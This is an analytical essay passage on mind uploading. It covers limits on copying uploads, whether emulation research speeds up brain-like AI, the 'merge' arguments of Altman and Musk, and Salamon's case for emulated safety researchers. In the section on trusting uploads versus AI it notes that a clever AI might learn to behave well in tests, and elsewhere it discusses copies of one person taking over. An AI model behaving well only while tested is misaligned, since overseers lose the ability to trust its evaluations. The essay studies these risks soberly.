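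**Limits on copying** would do the most for Ben. If each person could have only one upload, the contract lawyer would add one competitor instead of a million. Such limits would also protect uploads' own income and votes. If a fund pays everyone $20,000 a year and the number of recipients doubles ten times while the fund stays the same size, each gets about $20. A candidate could also win an election by copying one loyal supporter. Bostrom and Shulman therefore think that democracy and a universal safety net would require rules on digital reproduction.

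If uploads are persons, a limit on copying is much easier to defend than anything OpenMind did to Emma. The limit restricts Anna's freedom, but it doesn't involve deceiving her or altering her mind. It also denies her a power no human has ever had, which is to create a thousand adult voters in an afternoon.

Limits on copying are harder to enforce. Hanson thinks enforcement would take strong global coordination and a lot of surveillance, and that without them some country would allow copying and take the business. Bostrom and Shulman imagine a digital inspector that searches a private computer, reports only whether a crime is taking place, and then discards its memory of everything else. A treaty on copying would be easiest to enforce while an upload still needs 20,000 chips, because inspectors could simply watch the large data centres, but few people would see a need for a treaty then. Once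 an upload runs on a machine that fits in a cupboard, inspectors would have to search private premises too.

**Slower adoption** helps if people use the time to prepare. A government could allow a few uploads but delay mass copying until computers are more secure and most citizens own shares. If the government only postpones the first upload, it faces the disadvantages Hanson describes, and hardware will be cheaper when the ban ends.

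Some restraints might still turn out to be unjust, so Bostrom and Shulman propose that developers save copies of the minds they restrict. Society could then compensate those same minds once the danger has passed. Bradley and Saad doubt that backups would solve the problem, because somebody has to keep them safe indefinitely and decide which versions to save. Whether the promise is kept also depends on who has power later. Anna would have to trust biological humans to keep it while they are in charge, and Ben would have to trust uploads to respect his property afterwards.

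## How uploading research could produce brain-like AI first

Machines could overtake both Anna and Ben even if nobody is ever uploaded. To emulate a human brain, researchers have to learn a great deal about how brains work, and AI developers could use that knowledge to build brain-like AI long before it was complete enough to upload Anna or anyone else.

Early supporters counted this as a benefit. *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap for the technology by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), lists engineering "based on partial results" among the reasons for pursuing it. According to *Whole Brain Emulation 2* (2014), a blog post that quotes their list, this meant pattern recognition, AI and links between brains and computers.

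### The argument that emulation research does net harm

Some people who fear advanced AI have turned the same point into an objection. They would welcome a faithful human upload, and they don't object to most neuroscience, which they think is unlikely to reveal how to build a mind any time soon. They object to research that aims at emulating a whole human brain, and their argument has four premises:

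1. **Progress is gradual.** Researchers won't have nothing for decades and then suddenly have a complete working brain. Scans will slowly get cheaper and sharper, and researchers will understand some parts of the brain long before others.
2. **Partial emulations come before whole ones.** Anyone who can copy an entire brain can already copy a patch of cortex. A partial emulation need not talk or think. It could be an accurate model of how a single neuron changes over several days.
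3. **AI developers can use them.** Developers are good at finding uses for any new piece of intelligence, and they can combine it with methods they already have.
4. **Most projects stop partway.** Some features of the brain are so hard to measure or model that a project is much more likely to stall among partial results than to finish.

If all four are true, a serious attempt at uploading will usually produce more capable AI and no uploads. The critics think that AI much smarter than people would probably kill everyone, so they consider even a small acceleration of AI progress a serious harm.

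The kind of AI might matter as well as when it arrives. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) starts from Bostrom's view that brain-like AI is a more dangerous route to human-level AI than either emulating a particular person or designing AI from scratch. Brains are messy, which makes it hard for engineers to give a brain-like machine the values they want. An emulation is at least as messy, but it comes with whatever compassion the scanned person had. Eth therefore draws safety as a J-shaped curve, in which AI gets less safe as it becomes more like a brain, until it is so close to a real one that it has human values too. He places a simulation of a generic human brain, which is the kind of AI Schons expects first, between brain-like AI and emulation. Nobody knows whether such a simulation would be close enough to a real brain to be safe.

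### How good the odds have to be

A simple model shows how much the critics' conclusion depends on the chance of full success. Let H be the harm partial results do by speeding up AI, minus any medical benefit. Let G be the benefit of full success and q its probability. The partial results come out whether or not the project succeeds, so the research is worth doing only if qG is greater than H. If q is 0.1, G must be more than ten times H, and if q is 0.01, more than a hundred times H.

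This version assumes that every project does the full harm, even one that collapses in its first year and produces nothing. A fairer version adds r, the chance that the project gets far enough to give AI developers something useful. A project must pass that point to finish, so r is at least as large as q. The research is then worth doing if qG is greater than rH, that is, if G is more than r/q times H.

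| Invented example | r | q | G must be more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful partial results are certain | 1 | 0.1 | 10 times H |
| Most projects fail before producing anything useful | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 times H |
| Projects often get far but hardly ever finish | 0.8 | 0.02 | 40 times H |

The first two projects have the same chance of success, but a much smaller benefit would justify the second. A low chance of success therefore isn't enough to condemn the research. The critics need to argue more specifically that a project will probably still fail after it has produced something dangerous.

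The history of the field doesn't settle this. Researchers have had a worm's wiring diagram since 1986 and still can't emulate the worm convincingly, which suggests that q is low for a human. But those forty years of work on the worm don't seem to have helped AI developers much either, so r may also have been low. The critics accept that little has passed from brain science to AI, but they say this is because brain science hasn't got very far, and that a project close to a complete human brain would contribute more. That may be true, but their argument then depends on a stage of research that nobody has reached.

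Some supporters hope that uploads would protect humanity from dangerous AI, which would make G enormous. The critics reply that uploads could do this only if they had some important ability that AI lacked. Researchers would then have put that ability into a computer, and probably most of it some time before they finished the uploads. Partial results are therefore likely to be more dangerous when supporters expect a greater benefit.

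This is a good reply to them, but Anna wants to upload so that she can go on living. An emulation no cleverer than existing AI would let her do that just as well, so her benefit doesn't depend on an ability that AI developers would want to take. The difficulty in her case is that people who upload get the benefit, while everyone, including Ben, bears the risk.

### Whether a brain can be copied without being understood

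The third premise is weaker if researchers can copy a brain without learning how it thinks. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) describes a workshop that the Carboncopies Foundation held in March 2019. Koene, the foundation's founder, opened by warning that emulation research might reveal the crucial insights behind superintelligent AI, which people might otherwise never have found. But when he discussed this with Sandberg, they concluded that emulation research wouldn't necessarily lead to such advances and might not help AI much. Wiley explains that emulation depends less on understanding the brain's algorithms than on reproducing the low-level workings of neurons.

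Eth also says that brain-like AI requires more understanding of concepts, while emulation requires more knowledge of details. He hopes to exploit the difference by funding microscopic probes that record inside a living brain, because he thinks emulation is unlikely without them. But he also expects the probes to reveal how neural circuits are built and what they do, which a designer of brain-like AI would want to know.

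Koene and Sandberg know the field well, but both have spent years promoting or planning emulation, and they concluded only that it might not help. Sandberg also co-wrote the roadmap that advertised its uses for AI. Another speaker, Goertzel, called emulation a terrible way to develop self-improving AI and thought engineers would do better to design it directly. If he is right, developers have less reason to wait for brain data, though they could still use it when it became available.

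The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that anybody can copy a brain without understanding it. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (Byrnes, 2023), he argues that it's hopeless to measure and simulate everything inside every cell. Researchers therefore have to work out which details matter and which are just the way biology happens to carry out a function, and for that they need to know what the function is.

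Byrnes therefore expects that once people understand the brain well enough to upload someone, they will also understand it well enough to build brain-like AI, and that somebody will build the AI first. He gives several reasons why the upload could take years longer:

- Engineers who lack one piece of the puzzle can put something artificial in its place. The AI may still work, but the upload may no longer be a copy of the person.
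- Brain algorithms may run best on chips in a very different form. New AI could simply use that form, while an upload's existing memories would have to survive translation into it.
- Memories may depend partly on things that a wiring map leaves out, such as which genes are active in a cell.
- An adult's brain has spent decades learning to control one particular body, and may not work well without it.

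AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* compares this to the early days of flight. Someone who had built a mostly working mechanical bird could have adapted it into an aeroplane, which is much simpler. The comparison supports the claim that brain-like AI would come before uploads. It is weak evidence on whether AI developers need to study brains at all, since the Wright brothers built their aeroplane without a mechanical bird.

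Researchers might avoid helping AI developers by leaving the slow changes by which neurons learn out of an emulation. Critics reply that such an emulation might behave like its original for thirty seconds but couldn't work out new ideas. They say it would be safer mainly because it would be less useful, and that language models already do about as much. They think filling the gaps with machine learning is worse, because it shows AI developers how to join pieces of a brain to ordinary training methods.

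Supporters also point out that they would start with animals, and that an emulated mouse is not going to take over the world. Critics worry that someone else could multiply the model of the mouse's cortex until it had as many neurons as a human brain, and train it as an AI. This would require a model that learns as a mouse does, and brain modellers have made the least progress on learning.

Keeping the work secret until the first upload is ready would in principle avoid the problem, but a project that lasts for decades and employs thousands of people is likely to lose some of them to AI companies. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* predicts that people will move between uploading research and AI, and that AI developers will simplify what they borrow by leaving out biological detail.

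Even if an upload came first, brain-like AI might soon follow, made by modifying emulations of people. The same author argues that emulations would be easy to alter, and that an employer would prefer a modified worker with faster connections, better concentration and no claim to be a person. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI safety, similarly suggested at the Carboncopies workshop that if emulations could gain an advantage by giving up part of their humanity, the most capable ones might not be quite human.

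### Why a wiring map may be less dangerous

Byrnes thinks brain-like AI will probably arrive before uploads, but he strongly supports mapping the brain's wiring. He divides the brain into two kinds of system. The cortex and a few other regions run large learning algorithms. The hypothalamus and brainstem mostly do other things, including determining what the learning systems are rewarded for.

Byrnes thinks a map of the cortex mainly records what the learning algorithm has produced, and gives only indirect evidence of how the algorithm works. Similarly, developers of language models can look up every number inside them but still understand little about how those numbers produce an answer, and an outsider couldn't work out from the numbers alone how to train the next model. Byrnes also expects one more map to add little because neuroscientists have already published so many papers on the structure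 of the cortex.

The hypothalamus and brainstem, by contrast, contain hundreds of small circuits, each with its own job and way of doing it. Scientists have studied the hunger circuits because of obesity, but have neglected many others. By one estimate, there are a few thousand relevant groups of cells and researchers carefully describe about ten a year, so finishing would take centuries. A map could help them find circuits to study, but it wouldn't show what each circuit is for.

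Byrnes wants researchers to understand these circuits before they understand the cortex. Otherwise people may build powerful brain-like learners without knowing how to make them compassionate. Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, also argue that circuits for reward, self-control and social behaviour could help engineers design better goals for AI. They complain that existing maps leave out the deep regions where these circuits lie. They also complain that developers rely on people giving a model's answers a thumbs up or thumbs down, which may not change its inner drives.

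The critics agree that a wiring map alone wouldn't be an emulation, and they are less sure that it would help AI developers. But they distrust the idea of accepting slightly faster AI progress in return for much more safety, because AI safety researchers have often made that trade and, in the critics' view, got the speed without the safety. Defenders of mapping reply that this is a reason to examine each project closely, not to reject them all. The projects do differ, since a study of how the brainstem produces loneliness gives an AI company much less to work with than a study of how the cortex learns.

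This defence doesn't extend to uploading, though. Mapping can be fairly safe because it doesn't require working out the rules by which synapses change as a person learns, and those rules are a large part of the algorithm that Byrnes hopes people will discover late. To carry on Anna's life, engineers would need those rules as well as a map of her brain.

Byrnes accepts this consequence. He is pessimistic about Eon Systems' plan to turn a connectome into an emulation, but hopes the company will succeed in measuring one. But the safety benefits may come too late. In 2023 he thought it "not crazy" to hope for maps of whole primate brains in the 2020s, yet by late 2026 nobody had mapped even a whole mouse brain.

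### What $100 million would do

One 2026 estimate puts a number on the harm. It asks how much sooner advanced AI would arrive if someone spent $100 million on emulation research:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of one year's relevant neuroscience | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Advanced AI arrives sooner by | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

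In the central case, a year of neuroscience brings AI forward by 3% of a year, or about eleven days. The $100 million pays for 7% of that year's work, so it brings AI forward by a little less than a day.

The 3% estimate is a judgement based partly on the history of AI. Brain science clearly influenced the first artificial neural networks in the 1950s and the convolutional networks that learned to recognise images in the 1980s. It had no meaningful influence on the standard method for training networks, or on the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Sometimes ideas passed from AI to neuroscience instead. Computer scientists developed temporal-difference learning nearly a decade before neuroscientists found that dopamine neurons behave as it would predict. Neuroscience's contribution to AI over the last five years looks negligible, and the single most likely value for its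 future contribution in the estimate is zero.

An average of one day could mean that every such grant brings AI forward by a day, or that about one in 1,800 brings it forward by five years and the rest do nothing. The critics fear something like the second case. The estimate does allow for a breakthrough. Its high column makes neuroscience responsible for 10% of progress, which is equivalent to a 20% chance per decade of a discovery that saves five years. But it assumes that a dollar spent on emulation is about as likely to produce that discovery as a dollar spent elsewhere in the relevant parts of neuroscience. The critics say it is more likely to, because emulation researchers deliberately study whatever makes brains intelligent.

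Also, $100 million wouldn't be enough to upload anyone. At $30 billion, in line with Schons's optimistic guess for a human emulation, the central case gives about 240 days. That figure is very rough, since it assumes that every $100 million has the same effect as the first. Still, a donor considering a fly or mouse project can reasonably treat the risk as tiny, while one who wants to fund all the work needed for a human upload can't rely on the one-day estimate.

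### Forecasts of which comes first

Early researchers disagreed more about whether to speed up emulation than about what would come first. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon (2011) reports an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, where the vast majority thought emulation would be a safer route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly every kind of thinking. The Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of AI, published a report after a similar two-day workshop in 2011. The group's best guess was that humanity should not accelerate emulation, and the deciding reason was that doing so would probably bring superintelligent machines sooner.

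The report also contained the figure of 14%. *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, an online discussion in which readers quote the report, shows that this was the group's rough estimate of the chance that things would go well if AI designed from scratch came first, not a forecast of which technology would arrive first. The report said that brain-like AI was likely to arrive before emulation.

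One reader disputed this. He accepted that engineers would have working models of neurons before they had a whole brain, but said that getting from neurons to a mind might be as hard as getting from transistors to ordinary AI. Another reader replied that evolution has already shaped neurons for building intelligence, and that the brain is a finished example of how to connect them. This reply explains why brain-like AI should be easier than emulation, but doesn't show that it is easier than AI with no basis in the brain.

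AI specialists disagreed about how much emulation would contribute. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* describes a survey by Müller and Bostrom that asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI and let respondents choose more than one. Among people attending AGI conferences, 46% included emulation, but none of the respondents from the hundred most cited authors in AI did.

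Sandberg modelled when emulation might arrive in a working paper (Sandberg, 2014), and AISafety.info gives his median date as 2064. The site also reports that Hanson still believed in 2024 that emulations would arrive before other forms of cheap AGI. Few others agree, and for him to be right, emulation would have to overtake other AI research, which is now far ahead.

The most recent survey, *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), asked a slightly different question, about when digital minds might arrive. It defined a digital mind as a computer system that can have experiences, so an upload would count only if it were conscious. The 67 respondents, surveyed in February and March 2025, included philosophers, AI researchers and professional forecasters. Of the respondents, 89% thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI. If they are right, a conscious upload is also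 unlikely to arrive before AGI. Respondents considered brain simulations the type of system most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but expected the first digital mind to be an AI built with machine learning.

Caviola and Saad warn that the 89% may reflect confidence that AGI is coming soon and uncertainty about digital minds, rather than a belief that one must follow the other. They also probably recruited too many people who take digital minds seriously. That bias would tend to make respondents expect digital minds sooner, so it gives little reason to think the 89% is too high.

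### What uploading research can still add

AI has since moved further ahead of brain emulation. As of late 2026, the strongest AI systems can often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Their developers built them without scanning a brain. Emulation researchers are still working on flies, fish and pieces of mouse cortex.

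This lead makes H smaller. Partial emulations can speed up AI only if developers get them before reaching the same point without them. If the first useful ones appear in the 2040s and AGI arrives in the 2030s, they will come too late to speed it up. Byrnes's case for mapping is somewhat weaker for the same reason. In 2023 he expected language models to level off before they could radically transform the world, which would leave brain-like AI as the kind to prepare for. If AI in its present form keeps improving instead, mapping the circuits for human compassion may help less, because the machines that need better goals won't be built like brains.

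AI now seems to be helping brain science more than the reverse. Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect AI to drive much of the coming progress in mapping the brain and simulating its circuits. Even a superintelligent AI would need time to produce an upload, because technicians would still have to treat and image the tissue, and neurons grown for experiments take one to three months to mature. By one estimate, the first upload would come at least six months after AGI, and probably more than a year after.

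Uploading research could still do serious harm if AI stopped improving by other means. Current methods might hit a limit that the brain avoids, such as being unable to learn a great deal from very few examples. A discovery about how neurons learn could then advance AI by years, and some investors are already looking for one. Flourish, a company that has reportedly raised $500 million, wants brain data to find the brain's core algorithm, according to one of its neuroscientists. An uploading project might add little if such a company would make the discovery anyway, but it could also provide something the company needed to make it.

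Governments might instead halt AI development because it has become too dangerous. Uploading would then have more time to succeed, so q would rise. But H would rise as well, because AI would no longer be advancing on its own and each new idea from brain research could weaken the halt. Limits on large data centres wouldn't stop a neuroscience laboratory from publishing a better learning algorithm, so governments would have to decide whether to let laboratories publish findings on how neurons learn.

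## Uploading as an escape from AI, and the charge that it builds what was feared

Some people want to upload mainly because they expect AI to become far more intelligent than humans, and they think they would be safest inside a machine when that happens. Critics reply that an upload is itself a machine with a human mind, or something close to one. If so, people who upload because they fear that machines will displace humans may themselves be building machines that will do this.

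### The argument for keeping up

The defensive argument for uploading is that machines will surpass humans, and that humans who stay as they are won't be able to keep up and will lose their say in the future or even their lives. Uploaded humans could keep up, so the argument is that people should upload, or at least have the choice.

In *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post, Altman writes that superhuman AI will arrive unless humanity destroys itself first. He expects conflict between any two species that both want to be dominant, so he calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario." Otherwise, he writes, humans may be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence", like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. A merge, for him, could mean electrodes in the brain or just everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. Torres quotes the version Altman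 gave The New Yorker in 2016, in which "we get our brains uploaded into the cloud", and reports that Altman has signed up with Nectome. An essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional has since repeated the argument for a merge, on the grounds that humans will struggle to keep a grasp on the world without some fusion with machines.

Elon Musk makes the same point with apes. According to Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said in 2018 that *Homo sapiens* pushed other primates into small habitats and zoos after becoming much smarter than them, and that the same could happen to us. His answer is Neuralink, which he founded in 2016 to connect brains to computers. The Christian Science Monitor's *In rise of brain implants, blurring lines between man, machine?* quotes his speech at its 2019 presentation: "Even in a benign A.I. scenario, we will be left behind." He said a fast enough connection would give people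 the option of merging with AI. Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019) describes medical uses as his stepping stone toward this larger aim.

Roytburg reports that Musk was still saying so under oath in April 2026, when he described Neuralink's goal as "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis." The Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony* quotes a more modest purpose from the company's website, which promises to restore autonomy to people with unmet medical needs.

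Neuralink's implants aren't uploads, and Altman's merge need not involve uploading. Franco Cortese, a transhumanist writer, argues for uploading itself. In IEET's *Substrate Independence 101*, he says its supporters want to keep up with machines, not become them. He values uploading as a way to live longer. But if self-improving AI weren't a threat, he would rather use biotechnology, because even gradual uploading carries some risk of producing a different person. He hopes uploading won't prove necessary.

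Eon Systems gives the same reason for its work. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) writes that on the current path a few labs will build opaque AI systems while everyone else hopes these are aligned. He thinks uploading is a better option because an upload could run faster than real time and "keep up with AI", and would be "aligned" since it would have its owner's values, memories and relationships.

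### Whether digital humans could keep up

Musk's comparison with apes leaves out what the humans wanted. Gorillas lost their forests because people wanted the land and didn't care much about gorillas. A baby is far less capable than the adults around it but usually does well because they care about it. So whether people suffer from falling behind AI depends on the AI's goals and who controls it. In Musk's benign scenario, humans survive but lose their importance. Some people would consider that bad enough to justify brain surgery, but many wouldn't.

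Altman's argument about conflict has a different gap. A merge would end the rivalry between humans and AI only if every human merged and nobody built an AI without a human in it. Otherwise, merged humans would still compete with AIs, and unmerged humans would compete with both. Even a universal merge might not end conflict, since humans have always fought each other despite belonging to a single species.

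The claim that digital humans could keep up is the weakest part of the argument. Vance's magazine story *The Merge*, which shares its title with Altman's post, describes Noland Arbaugh, who in January 2024 became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. Arbaugh is paralysed from the neck down. A robot sewed fine electrode threads into the part of his brain that controls movement, and he can now move a cursor and play chess on a computer by thinking. The implant has improved his life enormously, but it gives him back abilities that most people already have.

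The neuroscientist John Donoghue, who founded an early company in the field, told The Christian Science Monitor that people already speak at about the speed of thought. He doubted that anyone would want hardware in their head to use a computer 20 percent faster. A better connection between a brain and an AI also wouldn't speed up the brain, which is the slowest part of the combined system.

An upload could avoid this limit because the brain itself would be running on a computer. Andregg points out that transistors are a billion times faster than neurons, but an upload needs many transistor operations to work out what each neuron does next. On current hardware, Anna could think only about five times as fast as a human, and AI developers would keep improving their systems.

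Cortese's version makes it even harder to keep up with AI. He thinks that pausing a mind and sending it to another computer as a file would be like brain death, even if an identical mind started up there. An upload might therefore have to go through gradual replacement again to move to better hardware, while an AI developer can copy a model to the new chips. Cortese also says that gradual uploading is much harder to achieve than destructive uploading, so people who follow his advice would probably upload later and fall behind again with each new generation of chips.

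Musk no longer seems to expect humans to keep control either. He said in an interview that it is hard to imagine humans controlling AI if they have 1% of the combined intelligence. He hopes that AI will have good values and that humans will at least come along. If that is the best outcome available, the AI's values matter much more than how many people have implants.

### The charge that the remedy produces the danger

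The critics' charge is an argument too:

1. People fear machines that match or exceed human abilities and displace humans.
2. A successful upload is such a machine. A near miss, meaning a capable human-like AI that fails to copy anyone in particular, is one as well.
3. So people who try to escape these machines by uploading help to create them.

Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* makes the charge most sharply, arguing that even Altman's good outcome would mean the extinction of our species. That is true of a merge in which everyone uploads, but Altman's post also includes merges in which people have electrodes or befriend chatbots, and those wouldn't mean extinction.

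Torres goes further and says that, by Altman's own account, the best case is that most of us will be enslaved and then eliminated. This misreads the post. Altman recommends the merge as a way to avoid a conflict between humans and AI, and he wants "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else." But Torres also asks who would own the computers and who could afford to merge, and Altman answers neither question in the post. If only the rich can merge, everyone else faces the conflict Altman wants to prevent, with merged humans on the AI's side.

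The step from the first premise to the second needs more support. People fear what a capable machine would do to them, not its mere existence. If someone fears that a stranger will take her job, she doesn't bring that about by taking the job herself. Similarly, if the upload is Anna, a machine hasn't replaced her, even though she now runs on one. The charge holds only if the upload isn't Anna or if it displaces someone else.

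| What the project produces | What it means for Anna, who tried to upload | What it means for Ben, who stayed biological |
|---|---|---|
| An upload that is Anna | She has survived, though she may not keep up with AI | A new competitor who can copy herself |
| A conscious upload that is someone else | She is dead and a machine has her name and friends | The same competitor |
| A near miss | She is dead and a human-like AI has her biography | A competitor whose values nobody knows well |
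| Partial results only | No upload, and perhaps more capable AI | Perhaps more capable AI |

Whether the charge holds for Anna, then, depends mostly on the disputes about survival and copying. If the biological view of identity is right, destructive uploading does to her what she feared AI would do, and does it sooner. If the psychological view is right and the copy is faithful, the charge fails.

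The charge still holds for Ben, because he loses in the same way whether or not the upload is Anna. But how much he loses because of uploads depends on what other AI exists. If ordinary AI has already taken his job, her upload hardly changes his prospects. If governments had halted AI development, uploads might be the only human-level machines, and people who wanted protection from such machines would have introduced them. The charge is therefore strongest in a world that has otherwise kept these machines out.

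Altman and Musk, who both make the defensive argument, face a simpler charge, which is that they are building the AI a merge would protect people from. Altman runs OpenAI and Musk founded xAI. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* reports that Altman and OpenAI have also backed Merge Labs, a company with $252 million that works toward joining brains and computers. Altman's answer in 2017 was that the advance toward superhuman AI "probably cannot be stopped." If he is right, it makes sense to prepare for it. But that doesn't excuse a company for speeding up the advance, because a later arrival would have given people more time to prepare.

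Andregg's post lists three uses for brain emulation: uploading, treating diseases, and discovering the algorithms for intelligence that evolution invented. Critics regard the third as the main danger, because they fear AI developers would use those algorithms long before anyone could upload. Eon Systems describes its mission as "emulating human-scale intelligence", which could equally describe building a human-like AI or copying a person.

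### What emulated researchers could do about AI

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon defends emulation but doesn't treat it as an escape from AI. She says a world with emulations is "not a stable state." If human researchers can design an AI as capable as themselves, emulated researchers can do it faster. Engineers could also test changes to an emulated brain and copy any version that worked better. Competition might erode people's original values, and many copies of one person might take over.

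But Salamon thinks the world without emulations isn't stable either. It could end in extinction, permanent totalitarian rule, or explosive growth of machine intelligence that people may or may not control. She thinks emulations would probably make a good outcome more likely.

Her main reason is that emulation could give researchers more time to work on safety. The United States was about four years ahead of the next country in building an atomic bomb. If the leading AI project had a similar lead and could run emulated researchers at a thousand times human speed, those researchers would have four thousand subjective years to work on safety. Emulated people are also fairly familiar, so others could prepare rules and institutions for them in advance. Because emulated people might live indefinitely, they may care more about the distant future.

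Another of her reasons is the pace of technology. She mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky's joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. As computers get faster, experimental AI programs think faster and become harder for human researchers to follow. Emulated researchers would speed up along with their computers, so they could keep track of the AIs they were studying.

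This is a good reply to the charge because it starts from the premise that an upload is a powerful machine. It adds only the claim that some powerful machines are less dangerous than others and could help people deal with the rest.

But the numbers have become less favourable since the talk. At five times human speed, a four-year lead gives an emulated researcher 20 years, not four thousand. One percent of the AI chips forecast to exist at the end of 2026 could run about 20 emulations. In four years, they would do 400 years of work, as much as 100 ordinary researchers, or a few hundred if the emulations worked day and night. A government could hire that many people for a tiny fraction of the cost. Faster hardware would help Salamon's case, but AI systems would also run on it.

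Emulations would also have to arrive in time. Salamon says she is most uncertain about this, because the computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience that emulation needs also speed up brain-like AI. If AI comes first, emulated researchers could help only if governments halted AI development before it went too far and kept it halted until the emulations were ready.

One 2026 calculation estimates how much spending money now would improve the odds in that case. It assumes that the first emulation takes T months to build once AI can do most of the research, that spending $100 million beforehand shortens this by Δ months, and that the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month. The money makes a difference only if the halt collapses during the Δ months saved. The chance of that is roughly hΔe^(−hT), which reaches its maximum of Δ/(eT) when h is 1/T. If T is 12 and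 Δ is 0.3, this maximum is 0.9%.

So even if the halt were exactly fragile enough to make speed most valuable, $100 million would improve the odds by less than one percentage point. The 0.3-month figure is a guess, and it is low because a very capable AI would redo most of the earlier work. Expecting less help from AI would raise the estimate, while doubting that governments would agree to a halt at all would make it much lower.

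### Whether an upload would be easier to trust than an AI

Salamon's argument requires emulated people to be safer than the AI they would be working on. Some opponents of emulation research concede this, since a true human emulation would be a human mind and so roughly aligned with human values. They still worry that it would be very powerful and cut off from other people, and that it might damage its own values while trying to make itself smarter. But they would accept these risks for a faithful upload, and oppose the research only because of the partial results along the way.

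Others argued in 2026 that emulations aren't clearly more trustworthy than AI, partly because a small error in the model could change a person a lot. The way neurons respond from one second to the next seems fairly robust, since people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and talk. The slower processes by which neurons change are more delicate. Sleep loss interferes with storing memories, and antidepressants alter how people process emotions. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for these processes might begin as Anna and drift away from her over days or weeks, as if someone were drugging her. A short test before release wouldn't reveal the drift.

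They also argue that developers can see more of what happens inside an AI than inside an upload, and will have spent far more effort shaping and testing it. This argument is less convincing. Engineers could also inspect every simulated neuron in an upload, and in both cases the hard part is understanding what they see. Shaping and testing an AI helps only if it makes the AI trustworthy, and a clever AI might just learn to behave well in tests.

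Their remaining reason is that humans aren't always trustworthy either, and nobody knows how even a perfect copy of a good person would behave in such strange circumstances. Anna's friends have known her for decades, which gives them better evidence about her character than any company has about a new AI. But they have only known her as someone who could be arrested, needed other people and couldn't copy herself a thousand times.

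It also matters whose values the upload has. When Andregg calls an upload "aligned", he means that it shares the values of the person it came from, so an upload of a dictator would be just as aligned as one of Anna. Anna wants an upload that shares her values, but that reassures Ben only if she wishes him well.

The defensive argument requires an upload that is both trustworthy and able to keep up with AI, but these aims conflict. The best reason to trust Anna's upload is that it is still Anna, yet to keep up she would have to change herself, probably many times. Making a person much smarter would alter her brain far more than an antidepressant does, and Salamon warns that edited brains "can become inhuman fast." An upload that never changed might remain trustworthy, but it would soon be nearly as far behind AI as Ben is.

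### Why people might come to approve of what they fear

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit suggests a psychological reason why well-informed people find the defensive argument attractive despite its large gaps. Most people who work on making AI more capable know the main arguments that it could be disastrous. Continuing anyway is uncomfortable, because nearly everyone wants to be the hero of their own story. Kulveit adds other sources of discomfort, such as sadness at the thought of becoming obsolete and the wish to be on the winning side.

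He expects ideas that relieve this tension to spread whether or not they are true. The most successful would let people believe that their work on AI makes them heroes, that history is on their side and that the future will be good. Successionism fits because it frames the end of humanity as an achievement. So do more familiar ideas, such as the belief that it is better for the good guys to build AI first.

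Kulveit doesn't apply this to uploading, but the merge fits his description well. An AI builder who believes in the merge can accept that AI will overtake humans, keep building it and look forward to joining it. Altman's post has the elements Kulveit describes, an unstoppable advance and a happy outcome for those who prepare.

The explanation fits some believers better than others. Cortese's essay gives fear of death and of superintelligent AI as reasons for uploading, but he explicitly opposes creating such an AI, so he has no work on it to excuse. Moravec was promoting uploading in the 1980s, when hardly anyone felt guilty about AI. Kulveit predicts that the tension grows as advanced AI gets closer in time and as people become socially closer to those developing it. Researchers could test this by surveying AI developers and similar people in other fields about the merge, but Kulveit supports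 his account with quotations rather than a survey.

One reader objected that it is bad form to explain opponents' beliefs by their psychology before answering their arguments. The reader added that someone could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety, since they also get to be heroes in a story about saving the world. Kulveit replied that he has similar concerns about beliefs in AI doom. He also says his essay is about why successionist ideas spread, not whether they are true, though he believes they are false and dangerous.

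Altman might believe in the merge because it eases his conscience, and it could still be the safest course, just as house fires could be common even though people who sell smoke alarms have a motive to say so. Whether it is the safest depends on how fast uploads could run, whether they would stay the people they were, and what AI would do to everyone else. Neither his motives nor his critics' are evidence on these questions.

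Motives matter more when people have to rely on someone's word. Andregg writes that a successful upload "should feel like you." Nobody can check this, because nobody has made a human upload, and he runs a company that hopes to make them. Anna has good reason to discount his assurance, but that doesn't give her a reason to believe the opposite.
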